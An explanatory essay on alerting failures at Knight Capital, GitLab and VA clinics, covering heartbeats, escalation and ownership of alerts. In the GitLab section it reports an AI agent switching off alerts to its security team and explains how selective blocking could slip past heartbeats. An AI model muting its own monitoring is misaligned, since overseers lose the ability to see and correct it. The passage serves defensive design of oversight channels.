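When the market opened, orders carrying the flag reached the eighth server and activated Power Peg. While handling 212 customer orders, the router made 4 million trades, an average of nearly 19,000 per order. Another part of Knight's system detected that the 212 orders had been filled but did not send this information to the router. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

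The effects were easy to see from outside. *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss* (Wagner, 2012) reports that shares in Wizzard Software rose above $14, from a close of $3.50 the night before. *Why did flawed trade software not trigger a shutdown* (Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced) reports that trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange was 12% above its recent average in the first minute and 116% above it by the third. Volume peaked at 9:58. The exchange's chief executive said that it had contacted Knight "within minutes" of the opening, and some Knight employees sent alarmed messages to managers.

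For most of the 45 minutes, people therefore knew that something was badly wrong. They had no diagnosis, and Knight had no procedure for acting without one. Its technology team looked for the fault while the router stayed connected to the market. Staff searched eight sets of software before they found the cause, according to two people briefed on the matter who spoke to Bloomberg News for *Knight trading loss linked to dormant software*.

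While trying to fix the problem, staff made it worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which left Power Peg to handle flagged orders on those servers too. Returning to the last working version is a normal response to trouble after a software release. The emails might have helped here, because an engineer who had read "Power Peg disabled" and knew what Power Peg was would have had reason to suspect the old code.

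Switching everything off was also a bigger decision for Knight than for many other traders, because Knight was a market maker, a firm that stands ready to buy and sell so that others can trade. According to Fortune's *Why Knight won't be the only one* (2012), market makers have to stay in the market unless there is a major error. Knight's error clearly qualified, but someone still had to make that judgment, and the SEC found that Knight had given its technology staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

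Knight had little chance of undoing the trades later. The exchange reviewed 140 stocks and canceled trades in only six, where prices had moved by at least 30%. Within days, Knight needed a $400 million rescue and gave its new investors most of the company in return.

### A display that relied on watching

Knight also had a risk display, called PMON, that showed the firm's positions (the shares it held or owed). When the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account that held trades the system could not match to a customer's order. Unlike the emails, the display had the attention of the right people at the right time.

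PMON did not show the account's $2 million limit, so staff had to know the figure to realize that Knight had exceeded it. It sent no automatic alerts about the firm's financial exposure. Its reports lagged and became inaccurate when trading was heavy, which is when a runaway program is most likely to need attention. The account also mixed positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from.

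PMON registered trades only after they had happened, and it could not stop the next order. Knight could easily have fixed some of PMON's other weaknesses by showing the limit beside each position and sounding an alert when a position passed it. The people watching would then have had no doubt that the figure was abnormal, but they would still have had to find the source, decide whether to disconnect it and reach someone who could.

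### What an automatic limit would have done

Knight's unwanted purchases and sales totaled about $6.65 billion. Spread evenly over 45 minutes, that is nearly $2.5 million a second, enough to take the position past the account's $2 million limit in less than one second. Trading was slower at first, but even at a hundredth of the average rate, the position would have passed the limit in under 90 seconds.

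If Knight had replaced its emails with an alert that reached the right engineer the moment the market opened, and the engineer had disconnected the router two minutes later, Knight would still have built up a position of almost $300 million, assuming the average rate. If it had lost the same share of this as it did of the full position, about 7%, it would have lost around $20 million. That is far less than it actually lost, but it assumes that the engineer could understand the problem and make a drastic decision within two minutes.

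An automatic limit doesn't depend on someone noticing a warning, understanding it and acting in time, because people decide on the limit in advance. A faster email would still depend on all three. The limit also works before anyone has diagnosed whether the excess came from Power Peg, a typing error or a bad trading strategy.

The SEC's market access rule, adopted in November 2010, already required brokers to have controls that systematically prevent orders from exceeding a preset capital threshold for the whole firm. Knight had no firm-wide threshold that could stop orders, and it had not linked the account's $2 million limit to any automatic control.

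As with automatic train stops, every false alarm from an automatic limit interrupts real business. Knight's router alone handled at least 1% of trading in US-listed shares. The firm's chief executive, Thomas Joyce, objected to market-run "kill switches" because they might shut down all of a firm's trading when only one area had a fault. IEEE Spectrum's *"Knuckleheads" in IT Responsible for Errant Trading, Knight Capital CEO Claims* replies that such a switch might have saved Knight a lot of money. Joyce's objection to firm-wide switches is reasonable, but it mainly supports placing limits closer to the fault.

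The SEC suggested one such control, a comparison between the orders entering the router and those leaving it. If a customer wants 5,000 shares and the router has already bought 5,000, the router should not send another order. This rule should cause few false stops, because there is seldom a good reason to fill the same order twice. It would also have shown staff that the problem was in the router, which would have spared them much of the search.

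Knight had an automatic control that rejected orders priced more than 9.5% away from the best market price at the time the router received the customer's order. It did not apply to opening-auction orders that arrived before the market opened, and all 212 orders were of this type.

A mistake at Citigroup's British trading business on May 2, 2022, allows a direct comparison between warnings and limits. A trader entered a figure in the field for the number of units instead of the field for the value. A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, showing 18 at a time. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA, 2024) found that the trader overrode every warning the system let traders override. Two "hard blocks", which the trader could not override, stopped $248 billion of the order.

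The Bank of England's *Final notice from BoE and PRA to Citigroup Global Markets Limited* adds that 65 of the 711 warnings came from hard blocks, and that the pop-up displayed them together with the rest. A trader could dismiss the list without reviewing it all. The hard blocks still worked because they did not depend on anyone reading the warnings. But they did not stop every erroneous order, and according to the FCA, Citigroup executed more than a billion pounds' worth.

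### Would anyone have understood the emails?

The SEC argued that Knight could have prevented the losses if it had made the emails part of its system monitoring. John Allspaw, an engineer who works on large websites, warns against this kind of reasoning in *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* on his blog, Kitchen Soap. Once people know how an accident ended, the warning signs seem obvious, and it is hard to imagine how they looked among all the other signals. Saying what staff should have done also does not explain why their actions made sense to them at the time.

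Allspaw asks whether the system had ever sent such emails before, whether recipients trusted them and whether the text gave an engineer enough to act on. The answers are not in the SEC's order. He also asks whether the order's account would read differently if the system had sent one email, or 10,000. Ninety-seven emails would have meant little to someone who received hundreds of harmless rejection messages every morning, even though the number sounds damning.

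The emails' wording did not help much either. Knight had stopped using Power Peg nine years earlier, so readers could easily have taken "Power Peg disabled" to describe the intended state. To see the danger, they had to know that the new program reused Power Peg's flag and that the installation should have removed the old code. The engineers who had planned the change presumably knew both, but the SEC does not identify the recipients. If the emails went to other people, quite likely nobody who read them that morning would have understood them.

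But staff could have responded usefully without fully understanding the error. The flag had probably been out of use until the new program began, so the error was probably new that morning. A filter for errors the router had not produced in the past month could have caught it, even if nobody on duty had heard of Power Peg. Staff could then have kept the new program switched off while they investigated.

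Whether Knight should have adopted such a rule depends on what it could have known beforehand. New software often produces new and harmless errors, so there would have been false alarms. Suppose each one cost $100,000 in delayed business, an invented figure. A fair estimate of the loss that a delay might prevent is the nearly $7.5 million that Knight lost in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to quote prices. A delay would then be worthwhile if about one alarm in 76 were true, which seems a reasonable bet on the first day of a new program. Using the $460 million loss instead would lower that threshold to one in 4,600, but nobody had that loss in mind on July 31, and including it would be the mistake that Allspaw describes.

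Hindsight may also make the technician's mistake look more careless than it was. Allspaw asks why the technician was confident that all the servers had the new code. *The Knight Capital Disaster*, a self-described second- or third-hand account, offers a possible answer: the installation script could not connect to one server, skipped it and reported success. The account differs from the SEC's order on some details, including the number of servers, so it is weak evidence. If the account is right, the technician also relied on a false notification.

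In a comment on the essay, the physician and accident researcher Richard Cook goes further than Allspaw and concludes that a fully objective account of an accident is impossible. He notes that in experiments, knowing the outcome biases people even after they have been warned about the bias. His conclusion applies to any judgment about the emails, including the one above.

The objection is much weaker when applied to the missing limits. Another commenter, who signs as JC, points out that well before the accident, the SEC had required controls on orders before they reached the market. Allspaw replies that the rule calls for "appropriate" thresholds, and that ten firms would interpret that word in ten different ways. This is true, but any firm-wide threshold below several billion dollars would have stopped the router early if Knight had connected it to the orders.

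Knight also had earlier chances to notice the gap. After the October 2011 loss, it fixed the system that had used the test data but did not broadly review its protection against erroneous orders from other systems. When staff assessed Knight's compliance with the market access rule, they mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that these worked as intended. They did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned, or that PMON could not stop an order. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first enforcement action under the rule.

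## GitLab, 2017: backup-failure emails that were never delivered

GitLab.com is a website where programmers store code and discuss changes to it. On the night of January 31, 2017, an engineer who was trying to repair its database deleted most of the live copy by mistake. When his colleagues looked for the daily backup, there wasn't one. The backup job had been failing and sending email alerts, but the receiving mail server had rejected them. Unlike the 97 emails at Knight Capital, these alerts never reached the staff.

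### Two failures, one hidden by the other

GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) attributes the backup failures to mismatched software versions. A daily job was supposed to copy the company's PostgreSQL database with a tool named pg_dump and upload the copy to Amazon's cloud storage. The database ran on PostgreSQL 9.6, but the job used pg_dump 9.2, which stops with an error when run on a 9.6 database.

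GitLab's software package contained both versions and automatically chose between them by looking for the database's files on the same machine. The backup job ran on a different server, which had no database files, so the package defaulted to the old version, 9.2.

The backup job reported its errors by email. GitLab used DMARC, a standard against forged email that lets a domain's owner tell mail servers how to treat messages that fail a check of their origin. GitLab had not set up DMARC for emails from scheduled jobs, so the receiving server rejected the error reports. A rejection usually leaves some trace on the sending side, but here the sender was an automated process with no other way to report a problem.

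GitLab does not say how long this had been going on, but it does say that nobody was responsible for testing the backups. A separate process deleted old backups, and GitLab (2017) suggested the day after the accident that this process may have removed the earlier ones. If so, it kept running after the backups had stopped, until the storage was empty.

### How the failure came to light

GitLab kept a continuously updated copy of its database on a standby server. That evening, the main server was overloaded by a surge of spam and a job that was mistakenly deleting the account of an employee whom a troll had reported for abuse. The standby fell too far behind to catch up, so engineers erased its copy to make a fresh one.

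The copying tool then printed nothing useful while it waited for the main server to start sending data. This wait is normal and can take up to ten minutes, but neither GitLab's instructions nor the tool's official documentation made this clear. One engineer suspected that leftover files were blocking the copy and deleted the database directory on the main server, believing he was on the standby. He noticed within a second or two, but only about 4.5 GB of some 300 GB remained.

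So GitLab's staff wrongly took silence from the backup job as a sign of success and silence from the copying tool as a sign of a fault.

GitLab's engineers discovered that the backup didn't exist only when they needed it. They had just erased the standby, and GitLab had never turned on disk snapshots for its database servers. Most of the data was saved by luck, because an engineer had copied the database to a test system about six hours before the deletion for an unrelated experiment. Restoring from that copy took about 18 hours, mainly because the test system had slow disks.

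GitLab lost roughly six hours of database changes, affecting about 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts. The code was stored separately and survived. Without the engineer's extra copy, GitLab would have lost almost 24 hours of changes.

### Why silence looked the same as success

GitLab's backup job sent an email only when it failed, and the mail server rejected those emails. Staff therefore received nothing whether the backup succeeded or failed.

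More nights without an email could not have proved that the backups worked. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the backups are broken and, independently, a 10% chance that the email channel is dead (both figures are invented). If the channel works, a broken backup soon produces an email. After a long silence, either the backups work (prior probability 95%) or both the backups and the channel are broken (0.5%). The chance that the backups are broken falls from 5% to 0.5 / 95.5, or about 0.5%. It stays there however long the silence lasts, because a dead channel never delivers an email.

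If a nightly email confirmed that the backup had succeeded, the absence of that email would mean trouble. But people are poor at noticing that a routine message hasn't come, especially when they receive dozens of others, so a program should check for it.

GitLab's *Prometheus monitoring for backups* proposes checking the backups themselves regularly, for example every hour, and posting an alert in the staff chat if the newest backup is too old or smaller than 300 GB, or if the backup process has failed. The size check matters because one engineer had found backup files of only a few bytes, which would have passed if the check had only looked for a recent file. The 300 GB minimum was probably too strict because it was the size of the whole database. pg_dump's copies are usually smaller because they leave out the indexes. A minimum based on the size of previous successful backups would cause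 fewer false alarms.

The proposal also mentions the emails may have been going to an inbox that nobody actively checked. If so, fixing DMARC alone might have changed very little.

### The two generals problem

An obvious fix is to make the recipient confirm each message. This helps a great deal, but computer scientists showed in the 1970s that it can't make both sides certain.

Two generals are camped on opposite sides of an enemy city. They will win if they attack together, but either will be destroyed if he attacks alone. They can communicate only by messengers, whom the enemy may capture. General A sends a message proposing an attack at dawn, but he won't attack yet because he doesn't know whether it has arrived. General B receives it and sends a confirmation, but he doesn't know whether the confirmation has arrived. If it hasn't, A will stay in camp, and B would be attacking alone. A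 could confirm the confirmation, but then he wouldn't know whether that message had arrived.

Sending more messages does not help. Suppose some finite exchange were enough. The sender of the last message cannot tell whether it arrived, so he must be willing to attack either way. The other general must then also attack whether or not he receives it, or the sender might attack alone. The exchange would therefore work without the last message. The same reasoning applies to each remaining message in turn, so the generals would end up attacking without having communicated at all, which they had agreed never to do.

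Halpern and Moses prove a more general result in *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment*. They show that when delivery isn't guaranteed, messages cannot make anything common knowledge that would not have been so without them. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. As *Common knowledge revisited* summarizes the argument, generals who follow a correct plan can attack only when the attack is common knowledge. Therefore, neither general ever attacks under any correct plan.

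Human oversight rarely needs this much certainty. Suppose an AI agent asks for permission to delete a folder and acts only after the approval arrives. If the approval gets lost, the agent waits, which causes a delay but no damage. The overseer may not know whether the agent has deleted the folder, but the agent can't delete it without permission. Withdrawing permission is harder because the withdrawal can also get lost. An approval that expires after ten minutes partly solves this, since it ends without another message.

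### Resending, numbering and escalating

Practical systems make failure unlikely rather than impossible. The sender repeats a message until it receives an acknowledgement. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of being lost, the chance that five attempts all fail is 1 in 100,000.

Acknowledgements can get lost too, which leads senders to resend messages that have already arrived. If 10% of messages and 10% of acknowledgements are lost, the sender receives no confirmation after 19% of first attempts, even though the message arrived in nearly half of those cases (9 of the 19 percentage points). A duplicate alert is only annoying, but a duplicate instruction to pay a supplier $10,000 could result in a second payment. Senders therefore number their messages, so a recipient's system that gets number 57 twice acknowledges it both times but carries out the instruction only once.

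An acknowledgement shows only that a message reached the point that sent the acknowledgement. If a mail server confirms receipt, the email may still be in a spam folder. For an urgent alert, the useful acknowledgement is one a person gives deliberately, by pressing a button.

Resending a notification works when the failure is temporary, such as a brief network fault. It would not have helped GitLab, because the mail server would have rejected every copy for the same reason. After a few unanswered attempts, the sender therefore has to escalate by switching to another channel, such as a phone call, or by contacting another person, neither of which GitLab's backup job could do.

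### Heartbeats

Resending and escalation both start with a message, so they do nothing when the sender has crashed or a scheduled job never starts. A heartbeat covers these cases. It is a message sent at regular intervals to show that a system or channel works, and a separate program raises an alert when the messages stop.

The method works because both sides have the schedule in advance. Halpern and Moses note that if everyone has access to the same clock, at five o'clock it becomes common knowledge that it is five o'clock, without any messages. Similarly, a program that expects a heartbeat at five o'clock gets information from its absence.

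GitLab learned that its backup-failure emails were not being delivered when it needed the backup. If a system sent a heartbeat through the notification channel every five minutes, and a monitor alerted staff after fifteen minutes without one, they would learn of a dead channel ten to fifteen minutes after it failed, depending on when the last heartbeat got through.

Waiting for three missed heartbeats may seem slow, but the delay prevents false alarms. If 1% of heartbeats go missing at random, the choice looks like this:

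| Missed heartbeats before an alert | Longest delay in finding a dead channel | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 minutes | about 3 a day |
| 2 | 10 minutes | about one every 5 weeks |
| 3 | 15 minutes | about one every 9½ years |

The last figure is too optimistic for most real systems because heartbeats often go missing several in a row, for instance during a 20-minute network fault. But if the system sent an alert after a single missed heartbeat, staff would learn to ignore the alerts.

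The right limit also depends on what the heartbeat covers. GitLab's *Monitoring WAL-E and backups on S3 Storage* specifies an alert when the continuous log of database changes has gone 90 seconds without an update, and another when the nightly full backup is more than 24 hours and 10 minutes old. A backup that finished 15 minutes later than the previous night's would set off the second alert. GitLab's *walgBaseBackupDelayed, WALGBaseBackupFailed*, a guide for the staff who receive such alerts, gives a limit of 30 hours. The longer limit delays the discovery of a real failure by almost six hours, which seems reasonable for a daily job. According to the guide, the alert should be rare, and the recipient should find out what interrupted the backup. GitLab (2025) recorded one of these alerts at 1:03 a.m. on February 16, 2025, whereas an overdue backup in 2017 had produced no sign.

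A job should also send its heartbeat only after it has finished and something has checked the result. If a backup job sends one as soon as it starts, the heartbeat will arrive every night even if the job crashes a second later. The best check for a backup is to restore it on a spare machine and see whether the data is there. GitLab's list of repairs included automated tests of this kind and the appointment of an owner for the safety of its data.

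### The whole path, checked from outside

A heartbeat tests only the parts of the alert path it travels. If GitLab's backup server had sent a heartbeat directly to a monitoring program every five minutes, the monitor would have shown a healthy server while the mail system rejected every failure email. To test the whole channel, the heartbeat has to go through the same mail server or paging service as a real alert and reach the device on which the overseer would receive it. Alerts can also fail at the phone, because the battery runs out or the owner turns off notifications for the app or changes numbers. An app can confirm heartbeats automatically and silently, so the overseer doesn't have to look at 288 of them a day. An occasional audible test, which the overseer confirms by hand, can check the last step, from the device to the overseer.

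The program that watches for missing heartbeats has to run on a separate server from the system it watches, because otherwise one crash would stop both. GitLab's *Periodic Job Monitoring* describes how the company now uses an outside service called Dead Man's Snitch. Each monitored job must contact its own web address every time it runs. If the service doesn't hear from a job within the expected interval, it alerts staff through their chat or pager system. GitLab added this because its other alerts only worked for jobs that had started.

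The company monitors its alerting system in the same way, with an alert that fires constantly and goes to the outside service. In March 2022, a change to the labels that route alerts sent this one to the wrong place. GitLab's *2022-03-16* (2022) records the problem starting at 9:00 a.m. and an engineer declaring an incident at 9:46. The problem affected no customers, and staff fixed it by noon. Because the alert fires constantly, staff could discover the routing fault without waiting for an important alert to go missing.

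The incident also exposes a weakness in the arrangement. Labels send the constant alert, or heartbeat, to the outside service and other alerts to staff, so their routes differ for part of the way. A bad label could stop the heartbeat while real alerts still got through. It could also stop real alerts while the heartbeat continued, which would be much worse because the heartbeat would wrongly indicate that alerts were reaching staff. GitLab's *2023-05-19* (2023) records another misleading signal, in which the query that produced a heartbeat had started returning errors. A missing heartbeat therefore warrants investigation but does not prove that alerts are failing.

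The outside service can also fail. Two monitors can check each other, but both could stop at once. As with the generals, adding another layer makes an undetected failure less likely but doesn't rule it out.

### What a second channel adds

If an email and a text message each fail to arrive 1% of the time, and their failures are independent, both fail 0.01% of the time (0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001). Sending 10,000 alerts through one channel would lose about 100 of them, and sending each alert through both would lose about one.

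This calculation depends mainly on the channels failing independently. Suppose that half of each channel's failures come from a shared cause that disables both. Each channel alone still fails 1% of the time, but both fail together about 0.5% of the time. The pair loses about 50 alerts in 10,000, so the second channel only halves the losses instead of cutting them by a factor of 100.

Shared causes of failure are easy to overlook because the channels look different to the recipient. Email and chat messages may arrive on the same phone and so depend on the same battery. Two services may rely on the same internet provider, power supply or login system, or take their phone numbers from the same outdated staff list. If one program decides whether to send an alert, a fault in that program silences every channel. GitLab's *Incident Review* describes an outage on December 5, 2025 at Cloudflare, a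 company that carries web traffic for many sites. For about half an hour, the outage cut users off from GitLab.com and made GitLab's internal dashboards and repair instructions unavailable when its engineers were likely to need them.

GitLab handled one such dependency better in 2017. It normally used GitLab.com to publish its website, so while GitLab.com was down, it announced the outage through a separate private installation.

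Technically independent backups can all fail if people neglect each one because they trust the others. GitLab left disk snapshots off for its database servers because it assumed that its other backup procedures were sufficient, and nobody could see that those procedures were failing. GitLab counted five backup and replication techniques and found that none was both in place and reliable. Having several may have made testing any of them seem less urgent. Two alert channels carry the same risk if people assume that each will catch what the other misses, so each channel needs its own heartbeat.

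### Who controls the channel

GitLab's backup job was responsible for reporting its own failure. This is acceptable as a first line of warning, but anything that damages the job can also damage the report. The danger is greater when the system under oversight can change settings, because a bug, a misunderstood instruction or an attempt to avoid interference might lead it to turn off its own alerts. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) says that OpenAI reported in October that an AI agent had switched off automatic alerts to its security team.

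An overseen system should therefore not control its own alert channel. It can send alerts, but it should not be able to mute them, edit the recipient list or raise the thresholds. Those settings belong under a separate account that the system cannot use, and any change to them should trigger a notification to a person through a route that the change does not affect.

A heartbeat from outside would reveal that someone had shut down the whole channel, but not that a system had blocked only the alerts about itself, because the heartbeats would still arrive on time. To catch selective blocking, the detector must also be outside and check the evidence directly, as GitLab's proposed hourly check would do by inspecting the stored backups instead of relying on the backup job to report a failure. Staff can also occasionally stage a harmless failure, such as a deliberately tiny backup file in a test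 folder, and see whether the alert reaches someone's phone.

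## Abnormal scan results in US veterans' clinics: alerts without follow-up

In clinics run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), alerts about abnormal scans reached the right people, unlike GitLab's backup alerts, which never reached anyone. The recipients opened most of them, but for about one alert in thirteen, nobody took any action in the next four weeks.

Medical records make this kind of failure unusually easy to measure, because researchers can check whether each alert led to the action it was meant to cause. The VA's record system sends each alert to a named clinician (a doctor, physician assistant or nurse practitioner) and logs whether anyone opens it. The patient's file shows what happened next, such as a repeat scan or a referral to a specialist.

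### What happened to 1,196 alerts

In *Timely Follow-Up of Abnormal Diagnostic Imaging Test Results in an Outpatient Setting*, Singh, Thomas and colleagues (2009) studied the follow-up of abnormal scans at a VA medical center in Houston and its five satellite clinics. Between November 2007 and June 2008, the clinics' patients had 123,638 scans, including X-rays. Radiologists marked 1,196 of them, just under 1%, as abnormal enough to need action, and the computer system alerted the clinicians who had ordered those scans.

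The alerts appeared in a window that opened whenever a clinician logged in or switched between patients. Clicking on an alert opened the message and removed the alert from the window. If nobody clicked on it, it stayed active for two weeks. In both cases, the alert was removed whether or not anyone had done something for the patient.

The researchers counted an alert as acknowledged if at least one recipient opened it within two weeks. A reviewer who did not know which alerts had been acknowledged then searched the patients' records for any response, such as a call to the patient or an order for another test. The reviewer found no response to 131 alerts. The team excluded 20 because follow-up would have made no difference, for example when the patient had died, and telephoned clinicians about the other 111. After the calls, the team ruled out 19 more, which left 92 alerts without timely follow-up.

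| | Followed up within four weeks | Not followed up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened | 908 | 71 | 979 |
| Not opened | 196 | 21 | 217 |
| Total | 1,104 | 92 | 1,196 |

Clinicians did not open 18.1% of the alerts, and 7.7% of all alerts had no timely follow-up. Opening an alert made little difference. Timely follow-up was missing for 7.3% of the opened alerts and 9.7% of the unopened ones, a gap that chance could easily explain.

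If the hospital had used its log of unopened alerts to find neglected patients, staff would have checked 217 cases to find 21 real problems, a predictive value of about 10%, and missed the other 71. The same research group had made a similar mistake in an earlier study by looking for missing follow-up only among unopened alerts. It put the failure rate at about 4%, roughly half the rate it found when it later checked all alerts.

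Clinicians acted on many results even though the alert had not been opened, because they learned of the result in another way. They could read the radiologist's report in the patient's file without clicking on the alert, and sometimes the radiologist called. The researchers looked at 74 alerts that trainee doctors had not opened but that somebody had followed up. The trainee had responded to 34 of them and a colleague to the other 40.

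Clinicians opened X-ray alerts more often than CT alerts, but they also failed to follow up X-rays more often. They opened 87% of X-ray alerts and 78% of CT alerts, and failed to follow up 9.1% of the X-rays and 5.4% of the CT scans. Opening rates alone could therefore have led a manager to try to improve the handling of CT scans instead of X-rays.

Of the 92 neglected scans, 62 had raised suspicion of a new cancer. Within nine months of the scans, 26 of the patients had a new diagnosis, which was cancer in 11 cases. Two patients died of the condition their scan had revealed, although the study can't show whether faster action would have saved them.

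The researchers had no comparable figures for paper records, which may well be worse. Singh told American Medical News (2009) that medicine was "far better" than it had been "without electronic health records" and now had to get from 92% to 100%.

### Why people open an alert and do nothing

The study did not establish why clinicians failed to act on alerts they had opened. One likely reason is that opening an alert takes a second, while acting on it may require reading old scans, ordering a new one and calling the patient. A doctor who opens an alert between appointments may intend to deal with it later, but by then it has gone from the window and the doctor has to remember it unaided.

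*Assessment of Health Information Technology–Related Outpatient Diagnostic Delays* (2020), based on the VA's own investigations of such cases, describes other ways this happens. One clinician missed a positive stool test while processing a batch of results and never ordered the follow-up colonoscopy. Another received a note asking them to correct an order and signed off the note without making the correction.

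The clinicians also had many other alerts to read. In a survey that Singh and other colleagues published in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2013, primary-care clinicians across the VA reported a median of 63 alerts a day. According to I.M. Matters (2013), 2,590 of the 5,001 clinicians invited replied, and 86.9% of them called the number of alerts excessive. About 70% said they received more than they could effectively manage, according to Fox News' *Some doctors miss test results with electronic records*, and about 30% said they had missed results that led to delays in a patient's care.

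These answers are weaker evidence than the Houston records. Nearly half of the invited clinicians did not reply, and those who felt overwhelmed may have been more likely to reply because they wanted to complain, or less likely because they were too busy. Clinicians also couldn't report missed results they never found out about. Information Age notes that missed results correlated with perceived overload, but this may be partly because some clinicians missed a result and then concluded that they had too many alerts.

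In an earlier survey, *The frequency of missed test results and associated treatment delays*, Wahls and Cram (2007) asked clinicians about missed results they had come across, regardless of who was responsible. Almost a third of VA primary-care clinicians reported that in the previous two weeks they had seen at least one patient with an important treatment delay caused by a missed result.

The problem also occurred outside the VA. In a 2016 study of commercial record systems, summarized by HealthExec, primary-care physicians received an average of 76.9 notifications a day, including refill requests and messages from colleagues. The counts are too old to show how many notifications clinicians receive today.

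False alarms are a weaker explanation here than at Washington Metro. A radiologist had judged that each of the 1,196 scans needed action, and the researchers found few that did not. But true alerts still compete for attention with routine messages in the same window, and clinicians can develop alarm fatigue toward everything that appears there.

### Two recipients and no owner

When a trainee, a specialist or a stand-in ordered a scan, the computer also alerted the patient's regular primary-care clinician as a safeguard. About half of the alerts (607) had two recipients.

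In Houston, 6.6% of alerts sent to a single recipient got no timely follow-up. If two recipients were each as careful and acted independently, both would fail to follow up on only 0.4% of alerts (0.066 × 0.066). But 8.7% of alerts with two recipients got no timely follow-up. Two people acting independently would each have to neglect about 29% of alerts to produce that rate.

The evidence that adding a second recipient fell far short of its expected benefit is much stronger than the evidence that it made things worse, which is fairly weak. The difference between 6.6% and 8.7% could be due to chance. When Singh and colleagues adjusted for the type of scan, the clinician's role and specialty, and whether the radiologist had also called, the odds of missing follow-up were about twice as high with two recipients, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.06 to about 3.5. The clinics also had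 not assigned second recipients at random, and scans ordered by a visiting specialist may be harder to follow up for other reasons.

The same pattern is clearer in the share of alerts that went unopened. Of the alerts sent to one person, 12% went unopened, compared with 24% of those sent to two, even though a click by either person counted as opening the alert. For scans ordered by trainees, who worked in these clinics at most one day every two weeks, 49% of alerts went unopened. By the study's definition, the regular clinician had not opened those 49% either.

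The researchers suggest that each recipient may have assumed the other would act, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. Either assumption would seem reasonable to the person making it, because the specialist knows why the scan was necessary and the regular doctor knows the patient. The researchers did not ask about this systematically, but seven of the clinicians they telephoned volunteered that the follow-up was somebody else's job.

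If missing a cancer is 100 times as bad as making an unnecessary check, a doctor should leave an alert to a colleague only when more than 99% sure that the colleague will deal with it. Few people who share an inbox can be that sure without asking their colleague.

Follow-up may fail even when doctors discuss the result. *Case Studies*, from the malpractice insurer Medical Mutual, describes a patient whose primary-care doctor, oncologist and rehabilitation specialist discussed her MRI findings but never agreed on who would tell her. She was in severe pain for several months before she went to an emergency department. *Delayed or failure to follow-up abnormal breast cancer screening mammograms* (2021), a review of research, also lists doctors' uncertainty about their responsibility among the causes of inadequate follow-up.

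Singh and colleagues recommend that every institution decide and publicize who must act on an abnormal result. An institution that does this can still alert a backup. The clinician who ordered the scan could be responsible for the alert until a colleague explicitly accepts it, with the backup notified only if the deadline passes without action. A backup who is told "this is overdue, and it is now yours" has much less reason to assume that someone else is handling it.

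If one named clinician is responsible for an alert, it can go unread when that clinician is away. The 2020 study of VA investigations describes biopsy results sent to a clinician who was on maternity leave and had no assigned cover. A covering clinician also needs enough time to read the alerts. One received more than 200 notifications in a day and missed an abnormal result. Clinics therefore have to transfer responsibility before an absence and count the extra alerts in the covering clinician's workload.

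### Searching for patients whose follow-up is late

A clinic can also look for patients who are overdue for a test, instead of checking whether anyone has read the alert. Singh's group built such searches for suspected colorectal, prostate and lung cancer.

Each search combined three rules. For colorectal cancer, the first rule selected patients with a warning sign, such as blood in a stool sample. The second removed those who did not need a colonoscopy, for example because they had recently had one or were terminally ill. The third removed those who had a colonoscopy within 60 days of the warning sign, leaving patients who were probably overdue. The limit was 30 days for lung cancer and 90 for prostate cancer. In a test on past records, 58% to 70% of the flagged patients actually lacked follow-up, according to AHRQ's *Using Electronic Data to Improve Care of Patients*, a summary by the federal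 agency that funded the work.

The group then ran a randomized trial with 72 primary-care clinicians at a VA facility and a private health system, half of whom received messages about their overdue patients. *Communicating Findings of Delayed Diagnostic Evaluation to Primary Care Providers* (Meyer, Murphy and Singh, 2016) gives the main results. Over 15 months, the searches covered about 118,400 patients and flagged 1,256. Staff read those records and confirmed 749 patients needed follow-up. The analysis excluded 16 of them because their clinicians had left, leaving 369 in the group whose clinicians received messages and 364 in the control group.

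By the final review, seven months after the warning sign, 73.4% of patients in the message group had had the appropriate evaluation, compared with 52.2% in the control group. That is about one extra patient evaluated for every five whose clinicians the team contacted. The median time to evaluation for suspected colorectal cancer fell from 200 days to 104. The trial found no clear effect for lung cancer, but that part included only 19 patients. Doctors diagnosed cancer in 13 patients in the message group and 10 in the control group, a difference that chance could easily explain. The trial was too small and short to show whether the messages helped patients live longer.

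### Emails, then telephone calls

The team first sent each clinician a secure email naming the patient, the test and the date. If the record showed no follow-up after a week, staff made up to three calls to the clinician or a nurse. If they could not reach anyone, they told the clinic's director.

| Step | Patients | Followed up | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure email | 369 | 41 | 11% |
| Up to three telephone calls | 328 | 225 | 69% |
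| Clinic director | 11 | 5 | 45% |

The email result is striking because the messages were infrequent and a person had confirmed every delay they reported. Each clinician's patients accounted for about ten confirmed delays in 15 months. Reducing false alarms may therefore not be enough if people are used to putting off messages that arrive by email. The researchers did not ask the clinicians why they had not responded.

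The table overstates the advantage of the calls, which appear about six times as effective as the emails. The team called only after the email had failed, so a call was also a second reminder. The calls also had longer to work. The three steps together account for exactly the 73.4% of patients who had been evaluated by the time of the final review, so the researchers apparently credited the calls with follow-up that happened months later, but credited the emails only with follow-up within a week.

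At the control group's rate, about 193 of the message group's 369 patients would have been evaluated anyway. The actual number was 271, so the whole sequence of messages probably accounts for about 78 of them. The trial shows that the combination of searching, emailing and calling worked, but it can't show how much the calls contributed.

The Houston study offers some support for calling, with a similar complication. Follow-up was missing for 11.3% of patients when the computer only sent an alert, compared with 1.5% when the radiologist also spoke to a clinician. Radiologists mostly called about life-threatening findings, which would have prompted faster action anyway.

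Calls have an advantage over email because the caller knows whether anyone answered and can ask what will happen next. Calling a nurse worked about as well as calling the clinician (70% and 68%), so staff need not interrupt the clinician. But even when staff reached somebody by telephone, 29% of the patients had no follow-up by the end.

### What the checking costs

AHRQ's grant of about $1.2 million for the project paid for developing and testing the method, so it is a poor guide to the cost of running it.

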